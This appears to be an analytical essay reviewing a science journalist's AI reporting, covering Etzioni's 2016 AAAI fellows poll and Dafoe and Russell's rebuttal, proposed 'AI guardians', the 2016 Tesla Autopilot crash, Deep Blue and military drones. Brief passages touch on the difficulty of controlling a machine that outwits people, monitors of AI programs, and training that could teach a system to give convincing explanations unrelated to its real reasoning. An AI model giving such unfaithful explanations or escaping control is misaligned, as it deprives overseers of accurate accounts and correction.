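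Etzioni relied on a poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are researchers with long records in the field. He told Greenemeier he had asked them when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense". By his account nobody expected it within 10 years, 67 percent said 25 years or more, and 25 percent said never.

The fellows had answered a different question, which the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Etzioni 2016 survey*, an entry in its collection of AI forecasts. The poll asked when we would achieve "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The AAAI sent the poll to 193 fellows in March 2016, and 80 replied.

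| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Superintelligence is a much more demanding standard than human-level AI. A fellow who expected human-level AI in 15 years and superintelligence in 40 would have chosen "more than 25 years". The poll therefore can't support the claim that human-level AI was at least 25 years away, which Greenemeier had asked Etzioni to explain. Etzioni also left out the six fellows who expected superintelligence within 25 years.

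Greenemeier could have caught the mistake, because Etzioni had published the poll in MIT Technology Review on September 20, about a month before the interview appeared. A bracketed note in the transcript would have corrected it.

Both pieces of evidence are now out of date. In 2019 the Allen Institute's own program, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions without diagrams on an eighth-grade science exam, and by 2026 general-purpose AI models were solving open research problems in mathematics. Several leading researchers now expect human-level AI within a few years.

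### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The best-known objection to the poll came too late for Greenemeier to use. Etzioni had used the poll in an MIT Technology Review article to argue that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. In early November 2016, the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

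Dafoe and Russell pointed out that he hadn't asked the fellows about a threat. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers such a question. More than half of those who answered saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance, or catastrophic, for humanity. Dafoe and Russell didn't mention how many of the 100 had answered.

Etzioni had judged the danger by the date, treating anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", and he found his answer counted as evidence that he wasn't worried. He and Dafoe wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should also ignore climate change. Bostrom's argument, which didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon, was that a machine more intelligent than the people who set its objectives could do irreversible harm in pursuing them,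 even without malice, and that finding a way to prevent this might take a long time.

Etzioni's published response was friendly and brief. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said the poll had provided "unique data". He didn't answer the point about the poll's question.

Russell and Dafoe were right about the poll, and their objection also applies to part of Greenemeier's interview. After giving the figures, Etzioni asked Greenemeier whom people should trust, "the people with their hands on the pulse or Hollywood?" But some experts, including Russell, were worried. The interview mentioned that Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had warned about AI, but not that leading AI researchers had as well.

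Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a later survey in which only 3 percent said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11 percent for malicious use. Researchers' concerns are still hard to measure, since someone can take a risk seriously without ranking it first.

### AI guardians

Etzioni proposed "AI guardians", programs that would monitor other AI programs. His example was a bank that uses software to decide on loans. Even if the software isn't given an applicant's race or sex, it may discriminate by using zip codes and other details that predict them. This would be very hard for a person to detect. A guardian would analyze the loan program's behavior to check that it obeyed the law, and would keep checking as the program changed. Etzioni insisted that the bank would still be responsible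 and could not use "my computer did it" as an excuse.

Greenemeier's introduction described guardians more broadly, as programs that could keep other AI from "becoming dangerous". This description makes them sound like an answer to Hawking and Musk, but a program that audits loans does not have to restrain anything more intelligent than its designers.

Greenemeier asked whether any guardians existed. Etzioni said there might be some trivial ones, but that the idea was "very much a vision at this point", and that he also wanted it to counter the image of AI in films like *The Terminator*. The transcript doesn't include the obvious follow-up question of how anyone would check the guardian.

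### Sharing control with a machine

Etzioni also told Scientific American that he would be uncomfortable in a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. He preferred a combined system, such as one that brakes if the driver falls asleep, because he thought a person and a machine together could be safer than either alone. Greenemeier had good reason to question this, because three months earlier he had written about a fatal accident with a combined system.

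On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a truck that had turned left across a Florida highway, killing the car's only occupant. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the truck's white side against a bright sky. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, later confirmed from the car's data that the driver was using Autopilot's cruise control and lane-keeping.

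For Scientific American's *Deadly Tesla Crash Exposes Confusion over Automated Driving*, Greenemeier consulted two university engineers. Ragunathan Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon said that computer vision systems typically use cameras of about two megapixels because they have to classify objects quickly. He also said that a reliable car needs to combine several kinds of sensor. Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, said that names like "autopilot" lead people to expect too much, and that no known method of software engineering could guarantee safety in something as complex as driving.

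Greenemeier also used company statements to give drivers more useful information than a general warning to stay alert. He reported that Mobileye, which supplied Tesla's vision technology, acknowledged that its automatic braking wasn't designed for a vehicle crossing the car's path and wouldn't detect one until 2018.

The story ends with testimony that conflicts with what Etzioni would say in October. Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving car project, had told Congress that Google's tests showed people couldn't always be trusted to "dip in and out of the task of driving", so the company had given up on shared control and was trying to build a car that did all the driving. Urmson had a product to promote, but the Florida crash was consistent with his account. Greenemeier didn't ask Etzioni about the testimony, at least in the published version.

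Greenemeier's Tesla article is about how loose language misleads drivers, but he once used such language himself, referring to the car's "hands-free driving". He then quoted Tesla's instruction that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel at all times.

The case for combining people and machines came up again in May 2017, when Greenemeier interviewed Murray Campbell for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. Campbell helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said that people play chess by relying on intuition and recognizing patterns, while Deep Blue searched between 100 million and 200 million positions a second. He thought the two approaches often complemented each other, in medicine as well as chess, and wouldn't want computers to diagnose patients by themselves.

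Campbell raised the main risk in the interview without being asked about it directly. Neural networks with millions of parameters are "black boxes" that can't explain their recommendations, and he asked how a doctor could trust one. His team at IBM was working on systems that could give reasons, and he suggested training them on examples of good explanations. Greenemeier didn't ask about the risk that this training might also teach a system to produce a convincing explanation that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

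Greenemeier quoted only Campbell, who still worked for IBM, so nobody spoke for Kasparov. The introduction mentions that Kasparov accused the company of cheating, but Greenemeier did not ask about the accusation. He did ask why IBM had refused a rematch, and Campbell answered that the company had achieved its goal and wanted to move on.

One of Campbell's recollections is also relevant to Etzioni's poll. When IBM hired the team in 1989, its members thought a computer could beat the best human players within a few years and other researchers thought it was still decades away, but it took eight years.

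### Russell among the film critics

Russell did appear in one of Greenemeier's stories, though not to discuss surveys. For Scientific American's *Ghost in the Sell* (2017), published as the science fiction film *Ghost in the Shell* opened, Greenemeier asked eleven experts which movies had come closest to getting AI right. Russell chose *Ex Machina* as his favorite AI movie, partly because it conveyed how hard it would be to control a machine that could easily outwit people and whose objectives conflicted with theirs. Russell's sentence on this is the clearest statement of the control problem in any of the stories examined here.

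Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, called the depiction of AI in the same film "completely wrong". He also dismissed *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, but thought the digital companion in *Her* was fairly realistic. The experts answer separately, without replying to one another, so this disagreement remains unresolved.

Other respondents described smaller risks. Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute expected driving jobs to disappear and machines to behave indistinguishably from people. Tuomas Sandholm, who had built a champion poker program, mentioned lonely people turning to chatbots, which he said was already happening in China. Several others just liked films with helpful robots.

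Etzioni, also quoted, said he was still waiting for a good portrayal of AI and offered to help any producer who wanted a script in which AI did good. He began his answer by calling the question the hardest Greenemeier had asked him "today", so it came from a longer conversation, possibly the one from 2016.

Greenemeier's introduction reveals more of his own opinion than usual. He called Hollywood's vision of AI "generally pessimistic and rarely realistic" without attributing the judgment to anyone. But the typical plot he described, in which an attempt to serve humanity goes wrong because of an overlooked technical flaw, is close to what worried Russell, apart from the killer robots.

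### Drones and Army robots

His military stories covered machines that could already do harm or soon would. Scientific American's *The Drone Wars* appeared around the tenth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, when the US military had more than 6,000 drones. The Army's fleet alone had grown from 54 to more than 4,000 in ten years.

The main interviewee was Mark Maybury, the Air Force's chief scientist, who disliked the word "drones" because trained pilots operated the aircraft from the ground. The other, former State Department diplomat Chris Bronk, described how live video from the aircraft helped soldiers see over the next hill. Greenemeier interviewed Bronk again in 2016, about Russia.

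Greenemeier gave the evidence of the program's opponents, though he didn't quote an interview with any critic. He included three counts of the dead in Pakistan. The US government acknowledged about 50 noncombatant deaths since 2001, the Long War Journal counted 138 civilians killed since 2006, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism put the number at 385 since 2004, including more than 160 children. He also cited Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, who had written in The New York Times that the strikes were no longer the most effective way to stop al Qaeda.

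He examined autonomy much less closely. He reported that future drones would need less human piloting and that the military wanted fleets able to coordinate themselves and "strike in concert". The difficulty he named was technical, since such aircraft would need AI good enough to adapt to changing conditions. The Air Force promised override controls so that people on the ground could redirect the aircraft. He did not discuss whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill, or who would be responsible if it chose wrongly.

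His story on Army robots the following year discussed no risks. *Bots of Burden*, published by Scientific American and also run by Live Science, introduced a six-legged scout that moved like a cockroach, a small wheeled robot that could jump nine meters, and a mechanical cheetah still confined to a treadmill. It quoted only Marc Raibert, the founder of Boston Dynamics, which made the robots. None of them was armed, which partly excuses the light tone, but the story is more like a product announcement than the others discussed here. Greenemeier also got the company's name wrong once, calling it "Boston Robotics".

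Scientific American itself was more cautious. In an editorial without his byline, the magazine proposed pausing the development of armed autonomous robots and wanted the Red Cross to work toward a ban. His own reporting doesn't indicate whether he agreed.

### His own views on AI risk

*Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, a Scientific American blog post from March 2016, is the only one of Greenemeier's AI stories explicitly labeled as opinion. It carries the blog network's standard notice that it reflects the views of the author, but it contains little opinion. Greenemeier had attended a public debate on whether to trust the promise of AI. He called the arguments on both sides "complex and nuanced" and didn't say which he found more convincing.

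Greenemeier gave the most space to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that AI depends on the unseen work of millions of people. Greenemeier adopted the point, writing that Lee Sedol, in his match against AlphaGo, was really playing against 30 million moves from earlier human games. That was only partly true, since AlphaGo had also trained by playing against itself. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it without learning from any human games.

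In 2016 Scientific American also published Greenemeier's stories on the moral dilemmas of driverless cars and on computers that hack one another. In 2018 he wrote about whether AI could solve Facebook's problems and about the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. In his introduction to *Intelligent to a Fault*, which Scientific American published that year, he mentioned "philosophical arguments" over AI's existential threats, but the story was an interview with a legal expert about who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

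Greenemeier was probably more interested in failures that had already happened, or soon could, than in the long-term danger that concerned Russell. He also seems to have thought that companies and filmmakers exaggerated what AI could do, much as he had thought technology vendors did when he was at InformationWeek. He could still have worried that more advanced AI would be dangerous.

News events explain many of his choices just as well. He wrote about Deep Blue on an anniversary, about films when one opened, and about Autopilot after a death. He met Etzioni at a conference in New York, so he may have interviewed him as much for convenience as out of conviction. If Russell had been available that week instead, the same 13 questions might have led to a very different article.

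All of these stories also predate ChatGPT. His bylines stop in 2018, so his views on later AI systems are unknown.
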